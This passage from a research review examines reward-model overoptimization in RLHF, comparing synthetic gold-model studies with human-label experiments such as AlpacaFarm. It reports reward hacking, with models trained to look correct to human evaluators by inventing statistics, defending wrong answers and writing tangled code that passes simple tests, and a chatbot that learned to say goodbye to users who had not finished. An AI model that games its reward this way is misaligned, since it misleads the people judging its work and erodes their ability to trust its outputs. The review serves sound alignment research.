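For the synthetic test, Knox and colleagues generated 100 versions of the task. They used each preference model to label pairs of three-step drives from the true rewards, then had a learner use the same model to recover the rewards from those labels. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model at every dataset size, with or without label noise. So a perfect match between labels and loss doesn't guarantee good results. For example, a reward of -1 per step makes an agent hurry to its goal and a reward of +1 makes it stay away, but both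 give the same total-reward preferences between drives of equal length.

They then taught 50 people the rules, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences. Using the true rewards and fitting only their scale, the total-reward model predicted these preferences with a loss of 0.62 and the regret model with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Even the better model left a lot unexplained, although some of the loss comes from people who reported no preference. When the difference in total reward was held constant, people still tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's position more.

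This mismatch mattered most when labels were scarce. With 18 to 90 human preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model, and with 181 or more, both always did. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model, and without them it did worse than random driving. An experiment that used total reward for both the labels and the loss would have missed the problem, because its simulated labels would not have depended on where the van ended up.

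This particular problem doesn't carry over to chatbots, because two complete responses to one prompt start from the same point and leave nothing unfinished, which makes the two preference models identical. A proxy for text can also learn whatever score best explains people's choices, whereas Knox and colleagues fixed the rewards when they compared predictions. The risk of assuming the answer does carry over, because a study with Bradley–Terry labels can't test whether human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

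### What the gold model and the proxy share

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold and proxy reward models all use the GPT-3 architecture, and their last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. A proxy that already computed the same features as the gold model would only have to learn the weights. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 such features, so tens of thousands of labels should be enough to estimate the weights fairly well. There is no comparable reason to expect human judgment to be a weighted sum of features that a language model already computes.

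Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Similar training makes the labels easier to learn, but it could also give the gold model and the proxy the same blind spots. If both overrate a strange kind of response, the gold score stays high when the policy starts producing it, even though people would dislike it. The experiment would then understate overoptimization, however badly the proxy had learned.

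Coste and colleagues respond to the worry about easy labels by pointing to the size gap between their gold and proxy models, which stands in for the complexity of human preferences. The gold model is about 5 times the size of the largest proxy and 1,000 times the size of the smallest. It also comes from a different model family, which should reduce the overlap in features.

A network's size limits how complicated its scores can be, but a large network's scores may still be simple. A gold model with 7 billion parameters might base most of its score on length, relevance and tone, and a much smaller proxy could copy that. Gao and colleagues' results show a clear capacity limit only for two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did barely better than chance. Above that size, larger proxies did better, but they may just have learned more from each label.

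### A student smaller than its teacher

Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, analyses a simple version of the size gap. The networks are perceptrons, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and answer yes if the sum is positive. A "teacher" perceptron with $M$ inputs labels the examples, and a "student" learns from them using only $N$ of those inputs. Even with perfect weights on its own inputs, the student gives the wrong answer with probability

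$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\frac{N}{M}}$$

| Share of the teacher's inputs that the student has | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 35% |

Sporre shows that the missing inputs affect the student in the same way as normally distributed noise added to the teacher's sum. By analogy, error-free argmax labels from a large gold model could act like noisy labels for a small proxy, with most of the apparent errors on close pairs. This supports Coste and colleagues, since the size gap would restore some of the difficulty that argmax labels remove.

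But the formula doesn't work if parameter counts are used in place of input counts. It predicts that a student with 1/160 of the teacher's inputs would be right only 52.5% of the time. Coste and colleagues' 44-million-parameter proxies are about 1/160 the size of their gold model, yet their reported accuracies are at least 60%. A small language model still takes the whole response as input, and it probably learns the most useful features first.

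Using this kind of size gap to study overoptimization has another problem. In Sporre's model, the inputs the student lacks are independent of the ones it has, so choosing the examples that a perfectly trained student scores highest would keep raising the teacher's sum on average. The gold score would vary a lot around the proxy score, but it wouldn't fall. It would fall only if the missing features got worse as the proxy score rose, as they would if the proxy rewarded detail but couldn't detect false details.

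### Accuracy on gold and human labels

If gold labels were much easier to learn than human ones, proxies should predict them more accurately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) is a useful case because its proxies have 7 billion parameters, more than half as many as its 13-billion-parameter gold models. The gold models relabelled existing pairs from HH-RLHF and a dataset of summaries, using Bradley–Terry sampling. The table compares the proxies' accuracy with results from Zhang and colleagues and from Pace and colleagues, who trained ordinary reward models on human labels.

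| Source | Labels | Accuracy on unseen labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | gold, with or without 25% flips | 60–75% |
| *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* | gold, sampled, HH-RLHF | 69% |
| *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* | gold, sampled, summaries | 76% |
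| Zhang and colleagues | human, HH-RLHF | 68% |
| Pace and colleagues | human, summaries | 71% |

Gold labels have at most a small advantage here, and a few percentage points don't mean much because the networks differ. The maximum accuracy also differs, at 100% for argmax labels and 75% for labels with 25% flips. Coste and colleagues don't say which labels their range refers to. If they measured it on the flipped labels, 60% accuracy corresponds to 70% on clean labels, and 75% corresponds to 100%.

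The highest agreement a reward model can reach is also lower with human labels than with argmax labels. If raters err independently on 17 to 25% of pairs, a reward model that matches 68% of their labels agrees with their underlying preference on 77 to 86% of pairs. It would then be closer to that preference than Coste and colleagues' proxies were to their gold model, assuming their figures are for clean labels. The estimate is probably too high, because raters and reward models both tend to make mistakes on close pairs. The comparison also favours human labels because Coste and colleagues used small proxies. Still, it gives little support to the idea that gold scores are easy to copy.

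The large proxies aren't decisive either, because the paper doesn't give the flip rate that sets the ceiling on their accuracy.

Larger reward models predict human preferences more accurately. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the data added about 1.1. When trained on all the data, their 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single human.

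A reward model can be more accurate than a single human, though. If raters err on 17% of pairs, one rater matches another's labels 72% of the time, whereas a perfect model of the underlying preference would match 83%. So even a reward model that performs as well as a person may have much left to learn. These results justify using a proxy that is too small to represent its target fully, but they don't establish how much smaller it should be.

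### How fast the error falls

Learning theory gives a more general reason to expect realizable targets to be easier to learn. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues start with a learner that chooses from a finite set of $|F|$ rules, one of which is exactly right. The labels have no noise, so the learner can discard any rule that gets an example wrong.

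1. A rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of cases gets through $m$ random examples without a mistake with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
2. The chance that any rule with an error above $\varepsilon$ survives is therefore at most $|F|(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
3. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{\ln(|F|/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidate rules and 5,000 labels, the learner can be 99% sure that any rule that fits every label is wrong on less than 0.4% of new cases. Doubling the number of labels halves this error bound.

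If no rule is exactly right, a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule. The learner has to compare error rates, which fluctuate by roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ from one sample to another. For infinite sets of rules, the general guarantees are

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{d}{m} \quad\text{(realizable)}, \qquad \text{error} \lesssim \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \quad\text{(otherwise)}$$

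apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error of the best rule in it. Cutting the avoidable error to a tenth takes 10 times as many labels in the first case and up to 100 times as many in the second.

Label noise alone doesn't necessarily cause the slower rate, since flipping every label with the same probability only multiplies the number of labels needed by a constant. Sampled labels can slow learning more, because they are nearly random when the two gold scores are nearly equal.

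These are worst-case guarantees, and Haussler and colleagues stress that actual learning curves can look quite different. When a network has more weights than training examples, the guarantees give no useful bound, but the network sometimes does well anyway. Most proxies have far more weights than training labels.

Physicists have worked out more exact learning curves for simple teachers and students. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) found that when a network's weights and outputs vary smoothly, its error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. Other networks can jump from poor to perfect performance if the student can represent the teacher's rule exactly.

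When a student perceptron learns from a teacher perceptron, *Neural Networks* gives an error that falls like $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight. The best possible learner reaches about $0.44/\alpha$. If the student can't reproduce the teacher, some error always remains. *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules* studies a teacher that reverses its answer when its weighted sum falls in a certain range, and finds that an ordinary student keeps making mistakes however many examples it sees. The error can also approach its minimum more slowly. *Statistical Mechanics of Soft Margin Classifiers* finds that for some rules the student can't reproduce, the error above the minimum shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

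The perceptron result also helps test whether the gold model and the proxy share features. If their features were identical, the argmax label for a pair would be the sign of a weighted sum of feature differences, which is exactly a perceptron's output. With 4,000 weights, Coste and colleagues' 46,000 comparisons would provide about 11 examples per weight. If the feature differences were also independent and normally distributed, the best possible learner would get about 4% of new pairs wrong. The weakest proxies in their study got 30 to 40% wrong, even after allowing for possible flips in the test labels. Real training does worse than the best possible learner, but a difference this large suggests that those proxies lacked many of the features they needed.

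Luo and colleagues divide a reward model's error into approximation error, which arises when the network can't represent the true reward, and stochastic error, which comes from limited data. A larger network reduces the first but can increase the second. They trained networks with 64 to about 20 million parameters on 16,384 synthetic comparisons generated from a known reward function. As the networks grew, regret fell, stayed about level across a wide range of sizes, then rose.

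Pretrained proxies seem to behave differently, since Gao and colleagues consistently got better gold scores with larger ones. A larger pretrained model has better features as well as more parameters, whereas Luo and colleagues trained their networks from scratch.

### Why optimization can fail on a realizable target

Realizability means that good parameters exist, but training may not find them. Suppose the gold score rises by 0.002 for every word up to 300 and falls by 0.002 for every word after that, but all the training responses are shorter than 300 words. The proxy can represent this rule, but it can also represent a score that keeps rising by 0.002 per word at any length. Both fit the training data perfectly. If the proxy learns the second one, it gives a 1,000-word response a score of 2.0, while the gold score is -0.8.

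More labels from the same source wouldn't help, because the guarantees above apply to new examples from the training distribution, and optimization changes the distribution. Luo and colleagues rule out the problem by assuming the data include enough comparisons between every pair of possible responses, which is impossible for free text.

Part of the guarantee still holds under best-of-n sampling. If the proxy badly overrates a share $\varepsilon$ of the initial policy's responses, the chance of selecting one of them is at most $n\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, this limit is 1% at n = 100, but it reaches 100% at n = 10,000 and is uninformative from there on.

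A researcher who doubles $n$ needs twice as many labels to keep the same protection against overoptimization if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/m$, and four times as many if it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the proxy can't represent the gold score, $\varepsilon$ may never fall below some minimum, and then no number of labels makes a large enough $n$ safe. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent limit unless something restricts how far the policy can move, because it can make a response common even if the initial policy would almost never have written it.

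Gao and colleagues also think that unfamiliar responses are the main reason the gold score falls. They compare this with simple noise in the proxy's scores. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected gold gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\text{variance of gold score}}{\text{variance of gold score} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

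When the gold scores and the noise have equal variances, optimization raises the gold score half as much as the proxy score and never lowers it. The gold scores in their experiments fell, so there must have been another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or a proxy that failed on responses unlike its training data.

It may not matter much whether a proxy's errors come from limited capacity or limited data. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. If they are right, whether the proxy can represent the gold scores matters mainly through its effect on the loss.

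However, n = 1,000 may be too small to show a difference, and validation loss didn't predict which of Coste and colleagues' proxies would over-optimize. A better test would be to train a small proxy on many labels and a large one on few, match their validation losses, and then optimize against each well past the peak in gold score.

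## Human labels and simulated labels compared

The experiments on label noise treated a gold model's score as the truth, so they can't show whether human labels would have led to more overoptimization. That requires a comparison with human labels, which few researchers have paid for. Aouad and colleagues, for example, leave tests with human preferences to future work. The most direct comparison is still the one Dubois and colleagues made in 2023 while building AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for trying out training methods on simulated feedback before paying for human feedback.

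### The AlpacaFarm experiment

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model, on 10,000 example answers and had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions. They then obtained labels in three ways:

- Sixteen crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test chose the better response.
- A pool of 13 simulated annotators chose, and the researchers flipped 25% of the resulting labels at random. Five of the annotators ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, with a variety of prompts.
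- A single GPT-4 prompt chose, with the randomness in GPT-4's output turned off.

AlpacaFarm trained separate reward models on human and simulated labels. It optimized against each with best-of-n, PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n picks. It measured quality as the win rate against Davinci003 on 805 test instructions.

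With human labels and with the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt, it never fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. With human labels, PPO did better, at 55.1% compared with 50.7% for best-of-1024. A developer who trusted the GPT-4 curves would have picked the wrong method and optimized the proxy score too far.

It is hard to tell how far the win rate fell under best-of-n with human labels. Dubois and colleagues report 50.7% for best-of-1024 in one place and 51% for best-of-16 in another. Either using 64 times as many samples made no difference, or they give two different sample counts for the same result. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a small fall would be undetectable anyway.

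### How noisy the labels were

Before the flips, the pool's labels matched the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person and 68% for one of the GPT-4 prompts. Agreement with people is therefore a poor predictor of whether simulated labels will reproduce overoptimization.

Dubois and colleagues also measured variability, which is how often one label differs from the majority of three more labels from the same source. The other columns below are calculated from variability, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. An "error" here is a label that differs from the one the source usually gives for that pair.

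| Source of labels | Variability | Implied error rate | Error-free labels that 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% | 6,900 |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | 20% | 3,600 |
| People | 0.35 | 27% | 2,200 |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | 35% | 1,000 |

The pool with flips is noisier than the people it simulates. By this calculation, flipping about 12% of the pool's labels would have matched human variability. Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the lowest of the rates they tried (0, 17.5, 25 and 35%) that produced overoptimization. The simulated curves therefore resemble the human ones partly because of how the rate was chosen.

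If the experiment flipped the pool's labels, a flip rate of 17.5% would have raised the variability to between 0.37 and 0.39, which is above the human figure. Yet the win rate fell with human labels but not at that flip rate. Human labels may therefore do some harm that independent errors don't, although other differences between the experiments could also explain the result.

Dubois and colleagues also used best-of-n to compare the single prompt and the full pool, each with and without flips. Without flips, the win rate kept rising for both. Flips seemed to be enough to make it fall even with the single prompt, and it fell most steeply with flips and the full pool together. So random noise caused most of the fall, and the variety of annotators added to it.

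### Problems with the comparison

GPT-4 picked winners without scoring the responses, so its choices didn't have to follow a single score or be transitive. It was also much more capable than the 7-billion-parameter proxy that had to imitate it. If intransitive or hard-to-represent preferences were a major cause of overoptimization, some overoptimization should have appeared with the GPT-4 labels, but the win rate was still rising at n = 1,024. This is mild evidence that noise matters more than the other two possible causes, but it isn't a test of either, because Dubois and colleagues varied only the noise in a controlled way.

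The three experiments also had different judges. People judged the models trained on human labels, the pool, without the flips, judged the models trained on its labels, and GPT-4 judged the models trained on GPT-4 labels. If a proxy had picked up GPT-4's quirks, it would have pushed the policy towards them, and GPT-4 would have rated the resulting outputs higher. Nobody checked whether people also preferred best-of-1024 to PPO when the labels came from GPT-4.

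The training settings differed too. The KL penalty for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with the pool's. The two penalties can't be compared directly, because the right penalty depends on the scale of the proxy's scores, but the policies did drift differently. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and after 80 PPO updates they averaged 624 with human labels and 863 with the pool's.

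Dubois and colleagues did have people judge a few models from the simulations:

| Labels used for PPO | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Pool with 25% flips | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The noisy pool reproduced overoptimization better than the consistent prompt did, but training on its labels produced a worse model. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, and recommend the pool for studying methods and the consistent prompt for training a model to deploy. The pool ranked the eleven systems they evaluated almost as humans did, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings.

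The 43% result also shows a problem that a purely synthetic study would miss. According to the pool without flips, PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, but people saw no improvement. Flips can't explain the gain, since that pool had none. The judges in the pool must have favored something about the optimized responses that people didn't. An experiment with a gold model would have shown only the ten-point gain.

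### Other measurements with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues' curve for summaries also rises and then falls. It is older and covers a much wider range of optimization. One of their over-optimized policies had a KL divergence of 250, compared with about 6 for best-of-1024. But the curve is for policies optimized against an early version of their reward model. The later version was also trained on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies optimized against the early one, so its training data included the kind of text that the early version scored too highly.

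They also had people judge best-of-n summaries up to n = 2,048. Quality held up much better when they selected with a reward model than with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score, people rated their summaries about equally. On this point, the human results agree with the synthetic results of Gao and colleagues, who found with a gold model that the two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score than against KL.

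The depth of the fall is much harder to compare, because human studies report win rates and synthetic ones report average scores. If the quality of each model's responses has a standard deviation of one, a five-point change in win rate near 50% corresponds to a change in average quality of about 0.2 standard deviations when judges always pick the better response, and nearly 0.3 when they choose with Bradley–Terry noise at T = 1. Five points is about the smallest difference that Dubois and colleagues could reliably detect with 805 instructions. Human evaluations of this size can confirm that quality rises and then falls, but not whether a gold curve peaks in the right place or drops by the right amount.

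More recent work has mostly avoided human judges. *RePO* (2025) cites Dubois and colleagues as the human counterpart to Gao and colleagues' experiments, but uses GPT-4 win rates for its own overoptimization curve.

One exception is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, in which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users of the company's chatbot would give a message a Love reaction (a heart). Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy on a mix of helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions, changing only the weight on Love reactions, and ran each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

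| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in actual Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

Whether this counts as overoptimization depends on what the chatbot was for. If it was meant to earn Love reactions, the proxy worked, because real reactions were still rising at the strongest setting. Helpfulness fell from the start, but that score comes from another reward model, and some of the loss is due to giving helpfulness a smaller share of the training. Three settings are too few to fit a curve like Gao and colleagues'. The results do show that people's reactions can keep improving while the chatbot develops a bad habit, as the most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished talking.

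### Mistakes that people make consistently

The goodbyes came from a pattern in the labels. Users tended to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. Random flips would have weakened this pattern and could not have created it. The same is true of Bradley–Terry sampling at any temperature, since both methods add random errors to the gold model's preferences without introducing a new systematic preference.

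In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of consistent human errors. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, both tasks with known right answers. They hired people to judge the outputs, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

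For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. There was too little human data on programming to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly run a few simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

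| Task and reward | Human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly ever more correct. The models had become better at making their outputs look right, by inventing statistics, arguing for wrong answers without contradicting themselves, and writing tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being careless. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the outputs became more correct, and their mistakes misled people far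 less often.

In these experiments, optimization raised the error rate. For the questions, the error rate on wrong answers rose above one half, and beyond that point more labels make matters worse. If every wrong answer had a 65% chance of convincing a single person, a majority vote of three people would accept 72% of them. In a synthetic study, by contrast, the flip rate stays the same however far the policy moves, and the final evaluation normally has no flips.

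Wen and colleagues' results also make human-judged curves look less trustworthy as a standard. If they had plotted only human approval, they would have seen steady improvement. Gao and colleagues named this kind of problem, the gap between labels and human intent, as their main limitation. Their example is a robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because that satisfied the people watching. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

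Even careful labelling leaves some gap between the labels and what users want. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project whose summaries pleased the labellers but seemed fairly poor to the researchers. They therefore trained their own labellers closely, until the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. That brings labels closer to what the researchers want, but the eventual users may want something else. Lambert points out that ratings collected in a controlled setting are only a proxy for those users' wishes.

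A gold model can share people's biases, because it usually learns from human labels. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators also shared them, preferring the longer response 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people, and responses with lists 63% of the time, compared with 69% for people. But in a synthetic study, any bias in the gold model becomes part of the definition of quality. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, a policy can raise its gold score by writing longer answers, which counts as an improvement in the experiment.

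To study a bias, the researcher has to put it in the labels and leave it out of the evaluation. Suppose B is 100 words longer than A, and the labelling program adds 0.5 to a response's gold score for every extra 100 words. B's score rises from 0.9 to 1.4, above A's 1.2, so every argmax label favours B. These labels have no noise and no cycles, and a proxy that can measure length could represent them perfectly. The proxy would still push the policy towards long answers, and the unadjusted gold score would show the damage. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment has the same design, with two simple tests as the biased label and the full set of tests as the truth.

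The proxy can also exaggerate a slight human bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary longer, their larger reward model preferred the edited version 89% of the time, as often as people did. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only about 65% of the time.

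### Why synthetic studies might exaggerate the problem

The comparison with people so far suggests that synthetic labels leave out some causes of overoptimization, but other features of synthetic studies tend to exaggerate it.

The studies with simulated labels use small proxies trained on little data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses proxies with 70 and 160 million parameters to imitate a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and collects labels for 1,000 instructions in each round of training. By contrast, Han and colleagues' Love model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on a million labelled messages, and their helpfulness model has 70 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more data both reduce overoptimization, so curves from the smallest proxies probably overstate it for a product like Meta's. The studies' small policies are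 less of a concern, because when Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most synthetic studies also train the proxy once and then optimize against it until it fails, whereas developers can collect new labels and retrain. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning would predict if the researcher covered the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh proxy for each:

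$$R(d) = d\,\left(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k\right), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gold score of $\beta d$. Both are proportional to $k$, so with four rounds the policy could move four times as far before the gold score fell, and the peak would be four times as high. These predictions are far too optimistic because they assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula must break down when $k$ is large enough. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows overoptimization but that each round helps less than the one before. A single-round curve still exaggerates the risk for a developer who retrains regularly.

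Researchers may also choose settings that make overoptimization visible. An imperfect proxy doesn't have to make performance rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other patterns that Khalaf and colleagues described in 2025, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Dubois and colleagues chose one pattern out of several when they raised the flip rate until the win rate fell, as did Coste and colleagues when they used flips to highlight overoptimization. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but the results are a poor estimate of how often overoptimization happens in practice.

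The gold score may also fall when quality hasn't. A gold model is itself a reward model, and it becomes less reliable as responses move away from the text it learned from. Coste and colleagues' study and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* both use a 7-billion-parameter gold model that Dubois and colleagues trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels. By the estimate above, those 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 2,200 error-free ones. Both studies of overoptimization therefore used, as their measure of true quality, much the same kind of model that Dubois and colleagues had already over-optimized.

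An unreliable gold model could distort the curve in either direction. If it gives good answers low scores because they are unfamiliar, part of the fall after the peak is not real. If it overrates the same bad answers as the proxy, the real fall is larger than the curve suggests. The AlpacaFarm results suggest the second possibility, since the simulated judges reported a ten-point gain where people saw none, but those results cover only one policy and one set of judges.

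Researchers could check this by having people compare responses from the peak of a gold curve with responses from well past it. About 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 60–40 preference. They would cost $60 at the 30 cents per comparison that Dubois and colleagues paid.
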